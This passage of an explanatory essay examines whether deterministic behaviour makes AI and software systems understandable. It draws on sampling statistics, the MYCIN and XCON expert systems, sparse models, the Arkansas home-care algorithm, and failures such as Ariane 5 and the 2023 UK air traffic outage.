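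Bellot and colleagues also proved exactly when an observer can rule a decision out. Suppose that the system knows nothing else about the patient. Let p be the share of patients who already have healthy blood pressure, and let s_A and s_B be the success rates of the two treatments among them. The observer can be sure that the system will not choose A if

s_B × p > s_A × p + (1 - p)

The left side is B's overall success rate in the worst case, where it fails for every patient outside the observed group. The right side is A's overall success rate in the best case, where it succeeds for all of those patients. In the example, p is 0.4, s_B is 1 and s_A is 0.5, so the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.8, and the observer can't rule out A. With the same s_B and s_A, the condition would hold if more than two-thirds of patients already had healthy blood pressure. Prediction therefore gets easier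 when the new conditions were already common in the old data.

The proof requires the system to have sometimes tried each treatment. If it had always given B, its record would contain nothing about the effects of A. Fully deterministic behaviour can therefore give an observer less information than behaviour that includes some experimentation.

### What a single greedy run leaves out

Even on a tested input, one answer may be a poor guide to the model's behaviour. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that a language model is a distribution over possible answers, and that testing only one greedy answer per prompt misses both abilities and dangers. They sum this up as "deterministic inference kills", but accept that regression testing, forensic replay and some reinforcement learning need exact repetition.

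The strongest part of their case is simple arithmetic. If a fault has probability q in each independent sample, the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is

1 - (1 - q)^n

If a fault occurs in 1% of samples, a tester has about a 15% chance of seeing it in 16 samples and a 63% chance in 100. A 95% chance requires 299 samples, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. If the fault occurs once in 10,000 samples, the tester needs about 30,000 for the same chance.

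If execution is exactly repeatable, greedy decoding gives the same answer each time. If that answer is sound, all 299 runs will be sound, and the tester will never see the fault. But a service that samples its answers would produce the fault about 10,000 times if it received the same prompt a million times. Random faults also take more runs to trace through a series of changes, since ruling out the fault in a single version with 95% confidence takes 299 runs instead of one.

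Joshi and colleagues report large gaps between greedy decoding and repeated sampling. When models classified short texts by sentiment or sarcasm, a majority vote over 16 samples was typically 8 to 22 percentage points more accurate than a greedy answer. On summaries that had to follow detailed instructions, Mixtral-8×22B's success rate rose from 49% to 68% when a selection rule chose the best of eight samples. On reasoning problems, a DeepSeek model scored 67% with greedy decoding and 82% with 16 samples. In safety tests, the same DeepSeek model gave a harmful answer to 3% of attack prompts with greedy decoding, but for 28% of the prompts, at least one of eight samples was harmful.

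These figures are better read as illustrations of expected results, not as dependable measurements. The values in the reasoning table are captioned as "simulated", the caption of the safety table refers to "our simulations", and a graph of classification accuracy is labeled "Placeholder".

Several of the comparisons would be unfair even if the numbers were real. The rule that picks the best of eight summaries uses the same scores that define success, including one based on a human-written reference summary, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. The reasoning test counts a problem as solved if any of the 16 samples is right. Some of the problems are yes-or-no questions, and 16 random guesses at each would solve all but about one in 65,536 of them. Comparing one greedy answer with one sampled answer would better test whether greedy decoding itself lowers performance. The safety comparison is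 more reasonable, because an attacker can keep asking for new answers and may need only one harmful reply.

Joshi and colleagues also treat deterministic inference and greedy decoding as nearly the same thing, but sampled answers can be exactly repeatable too. A tester can run a prompt with 299 different seeds, see how the answers vary, and replay the one that went wrong. Joshi and colleagues themselves recommend fixed seeds for evaluation. Their objection is a sound warning against judging a model by one answer per prompt, but it isn't an argument against repeatable execution. The 299 runs still cover only one prompt, and the fault may be much more common when a user words the same request differently.

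## How understandable large rule-based expert systems were

Rule-based expert systems should be the best test of whether determinism makes AI systems understandable. They draw conclusions by applying if-then rules written by people, mostly in terms their users already know, and many can print every rule they used. Two of the best documented are MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, and XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used daily to configure computers. MYCIN did well in tests, but no hospital ward ever used it, and medical students could follow its steps without learning why they were right. XCON's maintainers found the program harder to change as it grew.

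### How the rules run

A rule-based system has a set of rules, a working memory that holds facts about the current case, and an interpreter, the program that applies the rules to the facts. In each cycle, XCON's interpreter compared the conditions of every rule with the facts in memory, picked one rule whose conditions held, and carried out that rule's actions. These actions changed the facts, so other rules might apply in the next cycle.

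Often several rules apply at once, so the interpreter needs a policy for choosing among them. McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes the policy XCON relied on most. If one rule matches all the facts that another matches, plus others, the interpreter runs the one that matches more, on the assumption that its author wrote it for that special case. This lets an author add an exception later without changing the general rule, but it also means that nobody can tell from a rule's text alone when it will run.

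MYCIN used backward chaining, which means it worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism causing an infection. It looked up every rule that could help settle the goal and tried to establish each rule's conditions, which became new goals. When it needed a fact it could not infer, it asked the doctor. Given the same rules, facts and way of breaking ties, either interpreter goes through the same steps every time.

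### MYCIN's answers to WHY and HOW

MYCIN's rule 543 has four conditions: the infection is meningitis, the evidence about the organism is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids. If all four hold, the rule concludes that there is evidence for three kinds of bacteria, including *E. coli* (strength 0.4) and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2).

Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN was working on this rule. Its 23rd question was whether the patient was a "compromised host", someone with weak defences against infection. The doctor typed WHY, and MYCIN printed rule 343, under which a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. A second WHY produced rule 395, under which a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely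 not received corticosteroids. A third produced rule 543, with a note that its first three conditions already held.

The doctor then answered no to the original question. MYCIN concluded from that one answer, through rules 343 and 395, that the patient had not received steroids, and rule 543 failed at its fourth condition. When the doctor asked after the consultation how MYCIN had reached this conclusion, it printed rule 395. A doctor who knew that the patient was taking steroids could have seen which rule had gone wrong.

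MYCIN produced these answers by a simple method. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, explains that the program built a tree of its goals during each consultation and recorded which rules it had tried for each goal, whether they had succeeded and, if not, why. To answer WHY, MYCIN moved up the tree from a question to the goal it served, and to answer HOW, it moved down from a conclusion to the rules or answers behind it. In one example, the user asked how the program had established the result of a laboratory stain, and MYCIN replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question.

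The trace accurately records what the program did, because the program printed the same rules it had run. Few explanations of a neural network's output are as accurate about what the network did.

### How MYCIN combined evidence

The numbers attached to MYCIN's conclusions are certainty factors. When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, the combined factor is

x + y(1 - x)

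Suppose an adult with bacterial meningitis takes corticosteroids and is an alcoholic. Rule 543 supports *E. coli* with 0.4. Rule 535, which concerns alcoholics, supports it with 0.2. Together they give 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52, because the second rule closes a fifth of the gap between 0.4 and 1. Applying the rules in the other order gives the same result, 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.52.

Anyone can check this sum, but the result, 0.52, is harder to interpret and is not a probability of 52%. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN team's book, acknowledges that the experts' numbers mixed the strength of the evidence with the importance of acting on it. A dangerous organism could get a higher factor than its likelihood alone would justify, because leaving it untreated would do more harm. The team wanted to record the two separately but could not get that many numbers from its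 experts.

The chapter also warns that if too many rules apply, small pieces of evidence add up and push every hypothesis towards 0.99. By the formula, 21 rules with a factor of 0.2 each are enough. The team therefore trusted the factors to sort hypotheses into rough groups, such as high, medium and low, but not to rank them within a group. That was good enough for MYCIN's purpose, and the experts found they needed only four or five degrees of strength. Still, a doctor who saw 0.52 for one organism and 0.48 for another could have followed every step of the arithmetic and ranked the first organism higher, a conclusion the designers would not have supported.

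### What the traces left out

Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. The MYCIN team had expected that rules good enough to solve problems would also be good enough to teach from, but concluded that this "turned out to be false". Clancey's study of the reasons is still one of the most careful examinations of what readable rules leave out.

One of Clancey's examples is a one-line rule: if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline. The rule exists because this antibiotic binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN's rules contain nothing about bones or teeth. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalled puzzling over this rule in 1975, soon after joining the project. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

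MYCIN withholds tetracycline from every patient under 8, so people can predict this advice without knowing the reason for the rule. The reason matters when the rule gives bad advice. If a child has an infection that may be fatal and no other drug will work, a doctor needs to know that the danger is discoloured teeth to weigh it against the infection and decide whether to break the rule. The rule alone therefore lets people predict the program's advice but helps them much less in finding its faults.

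Clancey found that doctors often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, or did so slowly and tentatively. They had learned to go straight from the evidence to the conclusion because the steps in between were the same in every ordinary case. A complete justification would also have no natural end. Justifying the tetracycline rule, for example, leads within a few steps to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey thought most people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something familiar, such as the fact that nobody wants black teeth.

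#### The order of conditions and rules

The order of the conditions in a MYCIN rule determined the order in which the program pursued its goals and asked its questions, even though order doesn't change the logical meaning of "and". Rule 535 checked that the patient was over 17 before it checked for alcoholism. The age condition was there because people assume that children are not alcoholics, but that assumption appeared nowhere in the rule. If the two conditions had been swapped and the program had not yet learned the patient's age, it could have asked whether a young child was an alcoholic.

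The same device also encoded the overall plan of diagnosis. Rules 535 and 543 both check for meningitis first, then whether it is bacterial, and only then deal with particular bacteria. Going from the general to the specific is a sensible strategy that a student would benefit from learning, but MYCIN contained no statement of it to print. It did not even contain the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium. A student who asked why the program had checked for meningitis first could get only a list of rules in which that condition came first.

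When several rules could help with a goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, which reflected the order in which people had entered them. It therefore considered alcoholism (rule 535) before steroids (rule 543) for no medical reason. Clancey shows a run of nine questions in which the program moves from surgery to crowded housing, alcoholism, ear infections and burns. A student might well take this order for an expert's line of thought and try to imitate it.

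The order of conditions in a rule often reflected an expert's judgement, while the order of the rules themselves depended only on how they had been entered. The trace presented both in the same way. Rerunning the system would not have helped the student tell which order reflected judgement, because both were the same on every run.

#### What it took to supply the missing knowledge

Clancey also showed that better explanations were possible. One experimental program restated the conditions of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a general story of infection: an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies there and causes symptoms. It explained one rule about alcoholism by stating that alcoholics have weak defences and may inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which lets organisms in. NEOMYCIN, a new version of MYCIN, stated the diagnostic strategy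 separately from the medical facts.

All this knowledge had to come from outside the rules. Rewriting them for NEOMYCIN took many hours of discussion with the people who had written the originals, because nobody had recorded what each condition was for. If those people had left, some of the purposes might have been lost, even though every rule was still readable.

The rules were still easier to understand than a neural network's weights. Clancey could find these gaps only because he could read the rules, compare them and question the people who wrote them, and he credited the explicit rules with making it possible to examine and improve the system's knowledge. He criticized people who expected a trace of the rules to be a full explanation. A related argument is that the English labels in such systems make them look clearer than they are.

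### How XCON grew

XCON, first called R1, configured computer orders for Digital. Customers could choose freely among hundreds of components, so most of the computers Digital sold were one of a kind. The program added any parts missing from an order and worked out how the 90 or so components of a typical system should fit together. McDermott, who led the work at Carnegie Mellon University, recorded how many rules it had in its first two years. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives a later figure, and *Configuring the Computer System*, a University of Auckland course text that draws on an account from Digital, gives the last.

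| Date | Rules | State of the program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 1979 | About 250 | A prototype that handled simple orders |
| September 1979 | About 750 | Ready for formal testing |
| Mid-1980 | About 500 | Rewritten in a newer version of its language |
| December 1980 | About 850 | In use at Digital's assembly plants in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | A successor in a new language under way |
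| September 1988 | 10,129 | Still growing |

In the formal test, six experts checked XCON's work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Digital's staff expected the program to get at least 90% of orders right soon. But between May and December 1980, the plants reported problems with about 40% of orders. Wrong rules and missing rules each accounted for roughly a fifth of the reports. The rest came from errors in the component database, errors in the orders, and confusion among the people reporting. McDermott attributed the problems to XCON having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. Although people could inspect the rules throughout, they still discovered most of what was missing by observing XCON's failures.

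McDermott reports that two large additions to XCON in 1980, one for incomplete orders and one for customers with special requirements, needed almost no changes to the existing rules, as advocates of rule-based programming had promised. But the rewrite earlier that year had removed about 150 rules by cutting repetition, finding more general rules and simplifying the method. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece tends to make a program convoluted and harder for its maintainers to follow, and he expected XCON to need rewriting more than once.

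He was right. By 1987, according to Soloway and colleagues, about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year. That is about 12 rules every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, so Digital developed a new rule-based language, RIME, and began writing a successor in it. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call maintaining XCON a "nightmare" and blame this largely on rules whose functions nobody had properly specified.

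Much of the change came from Digital's products and would have burdened any program. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, describe a similar system at AT&T, where some products changed almost as fast. They regarded upkeep as the most serious drawback of XCON's rules, which had become too complex for one person to maintain. Digital responded in part by dividing the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise. AT&T instead used a language for describing products, with automatic checks for contradictions in the descriptions. The system's developers reported that this made changes much easier, though they were assessing their own work, so the claim deserves some caution. These remedies changed how people organised the knowledge and how much of its purpose they wrote down, but none involved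 making a program more deterministic.

### How one rule changes the effect of another

XCON as a whole was harder to follow than its individual rules, and one rule shows why. The Auckland text gives, in English, a rule with 14 conditions and 5 actions for deciding whether a certain disk drive can go into a cabinet. Several of the conditions have little to do with whether the drive fits. One is met only after the program has dealt with all the disks on a particular kind of connection. Another is met only when the disk spaces in a different type of cabinet are full. Two more require that the program has not already made the connections this rule would make. A maintainer can therefore read the entire rule and still need to know what many other rules do to tell whether it will run.

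The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of rules. A set of n rules contains n(n - 1)/2 pairs, so 6,200 rules contain about 19.2 million. Reviewing each pair for one minute would take about 160 years of full-time work, and half the rules would have changed within the first year.

Most pairs never affect each other, but it takes only a few that do. Suppose that a much simpler configuration program has two rules and uses XCON's policy of preferring the more specific one:

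1. If a disk drive needs a place and a shelf is free, put the disk drive on the shelf.
2. If a disk drive needs a place and no shelf is free, add a cabinet with one free shelf to the order.

A customer orders a disk drive, a tape drive and a cabinet with one free shelf. Rule 1 puts the disk drive on the shelf. No rule places the tape drive, so it stands on the floor by default. The customer pays for one cabinet.

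Now an engineer who wants backup equipment to be off the floor adds another rule:

3. If a disk drive needs a place, a tape drive is on the floor and a shelf is free, put the tape drive on the shelf.

Rules 1 and 3 both match the same order. Rule 3 matches everything that rule 1 does and the tape drive as well, so the interpreter picks rule 3, which puts the tape drive on the shelf. Rule 1 no longer applies, but rule 2 does, and it adds a cabinet. Rule 1 then puts the disk drive in the new cabinet. The customer pays for two cabinets because of rule 3, which contains no instruction to buy anything. Each rule is reasonable, the program will do the same thing every time, and the trace (rule 3, rule 2, rule 1) is exact. With three rules, the engineer would probably spot the problem in advance. That is harder with 6,200 rules, when someone in another department may have written the one that adds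 cabinets.

MYCIN's rules also interacted in this way. The program treated a condition as true enough to pursue only if the evidence for it was above 0.2. Two rules that each support *Streptococcus* with 0.1 give 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19, just below the threshold. A third rule of the same strength raises the total to 0.27, and the program then asks questions it would otherwise have skipped. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, experts sometimes chose their numbers with this threshold in mind. Some team members thought that authors could write each rule independently, while others compared every new rule with its neighbours before giving it a number.

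Dividing the rules into groups that affect each other as little as possible helps a great deal. If 6,200 rules fell into 100 separate groups of 62, only about 189,000 pairs of rules would lie within a group, about 1% of all pairs. But XCON's rules had been grouped by subtask from the beginning, and its maintainers still ran into trouble because every group read and changed the same working memory. Yen and colleagues therefore also wanted rule authors to state explicitly how the program should choose among competing rules, instead of leaving the choice to a general policy built into the interpreter. Large conventional programs have similar problems with hidden interactions.

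### Whether small rule sets escape the problem

One could reply that these systems were just too big. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) argues that many important decisions don't require a large model. When the data consist of a modest number of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and criminal record, a model that uses only a few of them (a sparse model) is often about as accurate as a complicated one.

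Her best-known example predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial risk score that ProPublica investigated. A reader can apply them in a few seconds and see possible objections, such as the different treatment of young men and young women.

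This is a strong reply. A list of three rules has only three pairs of rules, and nothing in it depends on an unseen policy. But the list is easy to understand because it is short, so the reply doesn't support the argument from determinism. It also leaves open whether people who can follow a small model are any better at noticing when it is wrong.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments with 3,800 participants in all. In the main design, people recruited online estimated the prices of New York City apartments with help from a model that added up weighted features of each apartment. Each participant worked with one of four versions of the model, which used either two features or eight and showed either its weights or only its predictions. Participants first guessed what the model would predict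 for an apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

As advocates of small, visible models hope, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow its good advice more closely than other participants did. The researchers also included unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. Participants who could see the weights were somewhat worse at correcting these mistakes than those who could not. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd apartment itself. When they pointed out what was unusual about it, the disadvantage went away.

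The participants were not property experts, had little at stake and used linear models instead of rules, so a judge or a doctor with a short rule list might do better. Still, the experiments show that people can predict a model's output on new cases without being able to find its faults, although the definition of understanding includes both abilities. To find faults, people also need to know something about apartments and have a reason to think carefully about the one they are looking at.

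### Home-care hours in Arkansas

In 2016, Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement with an algorithm for setting the weekly hours of home care given to disabled people on one of its Medicaid programmes. An assessor went through a long questionnaire with each person, and the algorithm applied fixed rules to about 60 of the answers to place the person in a category with a set number of hours. In The Verge's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care*, Lecher (2018) describes Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. The assessor could not tell her why the number had changed.

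The system assigned people to categories by written criteria, without chance or a neural network. But the people who lost hours did not have the criteria, and the assessors who visited them did not know how the answers determined the hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of recipients. During the litigation, it emerged that a software vendor had used a version of the algorithm that failed to account properly for diabetes. A separate coding error involving cerebral palsy had given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. In 2017, in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the state's Supreme Court upheld an order blocking the system, because the state had probably not given the public proper notice of the change.

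Readable rules are supposed to expose errors like these, and lawyers and the algorithm's designer did find them when they compared the software with the written criteria. Until then, the program had given the same wrong answers to everyone in the same position, and officials had treated its consistency as an advantage over the nurses.

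## How faults survive in large deterministic software

Most conventional software is deterministic and programmers can read every line of it, yet faults can remain in widely used programs for years. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and people who read the code often make the same assumptions as the people who wrote it.

### How many inputs there are to test

Suppose a function takes two 64-bit numbers. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^128 possible pairs. The table shows how long a computer would need to try every input at a billion tests a second.

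| Input | Possible values | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One 32-bit number | 4.3 × 10^9 | 4.3 seconds |
| Two 32-bit numbers | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years |
| Two 64-bit numbers | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^22 years |

A million such computers together would still need 10^16 years for the last row, far longer than the age of the universe. Many programs' responses also depend on what is already in memory, and a single kilobyte has 2^8192 possible states.

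Determinism saves some of this work because testers need to run each input only once, whereas a random fault can take hundreds of runs to rule out. But determinism doesn't reduce the number of inputs, so testers sort them into groups that they expect the program to treat alike and try a few from each. If they misjudge the groups, a fault can survive any number of successful tests.

### A fault in one line of arithmetic

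Binary search is a standard way to find an item in a sorted list. The program checks the middle item, discards the half that can't contain the target, and repeats this on the other half. About 30 checks are enough for a billion items.

Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described a fault in the binary search that he had written for Java's standard library. The program keeps track of the lowest and highest positions still to be searched, and finds the middle with this line:

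mid = (low + high) / 2

Java stores these positions as 32-bit integers, which can't go above 2,147,483,647. If a sum is larger than that, the stored result is too small by 2^32, or 4,294,967,296, and comes out negative. Suppose that a program searches between positions 1.2 billion and 1.6 billion of a very long list:

- The true sum is 2,800,000,000.
- The stored sum is 2,800,000,000 - 4,294,967,296 = -1,494,967,296.
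- Half of that is -747,483,648.

The midpoint should be 1.4 billion but comes out negative. No list has a negative position, so Java stops with an error. In C, the consequences are unpredictable.

The fault went unnoticed in Java for about nine years, until it broke someone's program. It had survived for two decades in Jon Bentley's 1986 book *Programming Pearls*, even though Bentley had proved his version correct and then tested it. He described the faulty line as taking the average of two numbers and rounding down, which is true of ordinary whole numbers but not of 32-bit ones. A proof that covered the machine's arithmetic would have ruled out the fault.

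The line is very easy to read, which probably helped the fault survive, because everyone who checked it saw a correct formula for an average. The fault appears only in lists of more than about a billion items, a size Bloch calls inconceivable in the 1980s. Even in a list of 1.6 billion items, a search for anything in the first half works, because the program never adds two large positions.

One fix is to calculate low + (high - low) / 2. In the example, this gives 1.2 billion plus half of 0.4 billion, or 1.4 billion, and no step exceeds the limit. Bloch also suggested a fix for C and C++, but a reader pointed out that the C standard did not guarantee it would work, and Bloch corrected it in 2008.

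### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the official inquiry, traced the loss to one number that was too large for the space allotted to it.

The rocket had two inertial reference systems, which measured its orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software, and one was active while the other ran alongside it as a backup. Their design came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, an earlier rocket.

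Part of the software aligned the instruments before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, keeping it running had let controllers resume a countdown that stopped in its last seconds, without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it so that the software would be the same as on the earlier rockets.

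The alignment software calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. It held the value as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't go above 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might not fit after such a conversion. They protected four and left three unprotected, including horizontal bias, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast.

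The failure then took less than three seconds:

1. At 36.7 seconds after the start of main-engine ignition, horizontal bias exceeded the limit in the backup unit. The conversion caused an error, and the unit shut down, as its specification required after any error.
2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit failed for the same reason. The main computer had no working unit to switch to.
3. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data.
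4. The main computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not happened.
5. The rocket turned sharply and began to break up at 39 seconds, which triggered its self-destruct system.

According to the inquiry, one ground test with simulated signals from the planned flight path would have exposed this fault, without anyone having to try 2^64 inputs. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, and simulations of the whole flight used software models in place of the real units. A person reading the code could see that only four of the seven conversions were protected. But the inquiry found no direct reference in the code to the reason for leaving the other three unprotected, so the reader could not have checked whether it still held for the new rocket.

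### The UK air traffic failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris stopped the software that processes flight plans for NATS, the company that provides air traffic control over the UK. NATS reported that the system had handled more than 15 million plans in five years without this failure.

The software had to extract the UK part of each route. It received two descriptions of the route in one file: the airline's original plan, and a longer list to which Eurocontrol, the body that coordinates European air traffic, had added waypoints. Waypoints are named places along a route, and some names are used for more than one place. The software used the longer list to find where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace, then looked for those points in the original plan. If the exit point was missing, it tried the next waypoint after that point.

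| Waypoint | Role in the longer list | In the original plan? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| APSOV | Entry to UK airspace | Yes |
| SITET | Exit from UK airspace | No |
| ETRAT | Next point after the exit | No |
| DVL | Next point again, Deauville in France | Yes, but as Devil's Lake in North Dakota |

The software matched the two DVLs, although they are about 4,000 nautical miles apart. As a result, the flight appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it, and the software could not extract a route. It raised a critical error and stopped, to avoid giving controllers wrong information. The backup system took over, received the same plan, went through the same steps and stopped too. This all took less than 20 seconds.

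NATS listed six conditions that a plan had to meet to cause this. For example, two waypoints had to share a name, with one on each side of UK airspace, and the original plan had to omit both the exit point and the second waypoint. Every step in the table is easy to follow once someone knows which plan to look at. Nobody knew this that morning, because the log recorded that the system had stopped but did not identify the plan responsible.

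The UK's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), commissioned an outside panel to investigate. The panel's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains why restarting the software didn't help. Restarting a computer often clears a fault caused by an unusual state of its memory, but this fault was caused by a flight plan stored in a separate message system. That system kept each plan at the front of a queue until the processing software confirmed that it had dealt with it. The software stopped before it could confirm this one, so every time engineers reconnected the two systems, the same plan arrived and stopped the software again.

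More than four hours after the failure, NATS contacted the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft. Within about half an hour, its engineers worked out that the plan had to be moved out of the queue, although they did not yet know what was wrong with it. Automatic processing resumed just before 14:30. In the meantime, staff entered about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the 700 to 800 processed in a typical busy hour. The CAA estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 people.

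The long record of success was weaker evidence than it seems. If one plan in 5 million could stop the system, it would still have about a 5% chance of processing 15 million without a failure. At 3 million plans a year, it would fail about every 20 months on average. This calculation assumes that the plans are independent, which is only roughly true. The software had also changed in 2021, so the version that failed had a record shorter than five years.

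### Why identical backups fail together

Backups work well against random hardware faults. Suppose that each unit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down during a mission, independently of the others. The chance that two both break down is 1 in a million. Now suppose that all the units also contain the same software fault, and that the chance of meeting an input that triggers it is s. With n units, each with a chance p of random breakdown, the chance of losing them all is

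s + (1 - s) × p^n

If s is 1 in 10,000, the total probability of failure with two units is about 1.01 in 10,000. A third unit reduces it to almost exactly 1 in 10,000, and adding more identical units can't bring it below that. Engineers call a failure shared by all the units a common-mode failure.

A backup that runs the same deterministic software as the primary system gives no protection against a fault triggered by input they share. Both inertial reference units on Ariane 5 measured the same acceleration, and both NATS systems received the same flight plan. Each pair ran the same software on the same input, so both members failed in the same way. The two NATS systems had separate power supplies and data feeds and were in separate rooms, but this did not prevent the failure. Two copies of a neural network with the same weights, both using greedy decoding, are an equally poor check on each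 other.

A backup with different software could avoid the problem. NATS uses different software in its most safety-critical systems, such as radio and radar, but said the main obstacle elsewhere was the cost of developing, integrating and checking it. Neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of any air traffic provider that used different backup software for flight plans. Different software also helps only if the second team avoids the first team's mistake. For example, a second Ariane 5 team working from the same specification would not have been given the new flight path either.

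A cheaper remedy is to keep a bad input from reaching the backup. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented the backup from receiving a flight plan that had already stopped the primary system. NATS defended the shutdown, arguing that the software could not determine whether the fault lay in one plan or many, and that skipping a plan might leave controllers without information about an aircraft. The panel still thought the system should have set the plan aside, for example by quarantining it.

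The panel's argument is stronger, because a system can set a plan aside and alert a person to enter it by hand, as NATS staff already did with the few plans that the software rejected. The shutdown did protect aircraft, and NATS found no safety incidents that day. Controllers had four hours of stored flight data and a slow manual alternative. On Ariane 5, shutting down after an error led to the loss of the rocket because it had nothing else to steer by. The inquiry therefore recommended that guidance units keep sending their best estimates, and the European Space Agency promised in its response, *Ariane 501* (1996), that a detected fault would no longer shut down the processor.

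### How exact repetition helped the investigators

The same property that made the backups fail too also made both failures easier to explain. After the Ariane 5 accident, investigators ran the unit's software on a computer with the actual flight data and reproduced the whole chain of events. They also recovered both units from the wreckage and read the error details stored in the units' memory. Within seven weeks of the explosion, they could state the cause beyond reasonable doubt.

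In the NATS case, a replay corrected the official explanation. NATS had first reported that the manufacturer's original 2018 software lacked the logic to keep the search for an exit point from going back past the entry point. On this account, the programmers had missed this logic even though NATS's own design guide described it, so the system had been vulnerable from the start.

In June 2024, a NATS engineer rebuilt the 2018 system in a simulator and gave it the flight plan from August 2023. The system passed the plan to staff for manual processing and continued with the others. The 2018 software lacked the same logic, but it had a second check, unknown to NATS, that recognised an exit before an entry as invalid. The manufacturer rewrote this part of the code in 2021 to handle a change in how aircraft could cross the airspace, and the new version did not include the check.

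NATS had tested the 2021 version with more than 400,000 flight plans. Some contained other combinations of duplicate waypoints, but none met all six conditions. The old tests had never triggered the missing check, so replaying them could not reveal that it was gone. Revealing this required replaying the plan that had caused the failure. That replay also weakened NATS's argument that handing the plan to staff had been impractical, since the older software had done so.

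### Why Therac-25 is a different case

Therac-25 is a poor example of deterministic failure because some of its faults depended on timing. This radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal, and lists of software disasters often include it alongside Ariane 5.

The machine's software ran several tasks at the same time. If an operator chose the wrong type of beam and corrected the entry within a few seconds, while the machine was still adjusting its magnets, one task could miss the correction. The screen then showed the new setting while part of the machine was still set up for the old one. If the operator typed the same keys more slowly, the machine delivered the correct treatment. The manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the fault at first, and a hospital physicist and an operator reproduced it only by entering the data fast enough.

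The Therac-25 software can be called deterministic if the exact timing of every keystroke and task counts as part of the input. But nobody recorded that timing, so in practice the machine did not repeat its behaviour. Bloch notes that completely testing a program with concurrent tasks would mean covering all its internal states, which is impossible in practice. More repeatable software would have made the Therac-25 fault easier to find, but it would not have helped with Ariane 5 or NATS, whose software already gave the same result every time.

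### The flaws that AI tools found in 2026

In 2026, AI tools helped people find flaws in existing software much faster. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reported in mid-November that organisations had registered more than 100,000 security vulnerabilities since January, over twice the total for all of 2025. According to the security firm VulnCheck, researchers had found most of them with the help of AI. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to figures from Google's threat researchers cited in *Google* (Greig, 2026).

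These figures count discovered flaws, so they don't show that software became twice as faulty in a year, and nobody knows how many flaws remain. Some were in new code, and some depend on timing. But many were in open-source programs, and nobody had found and reported them even though anyone could read the code.

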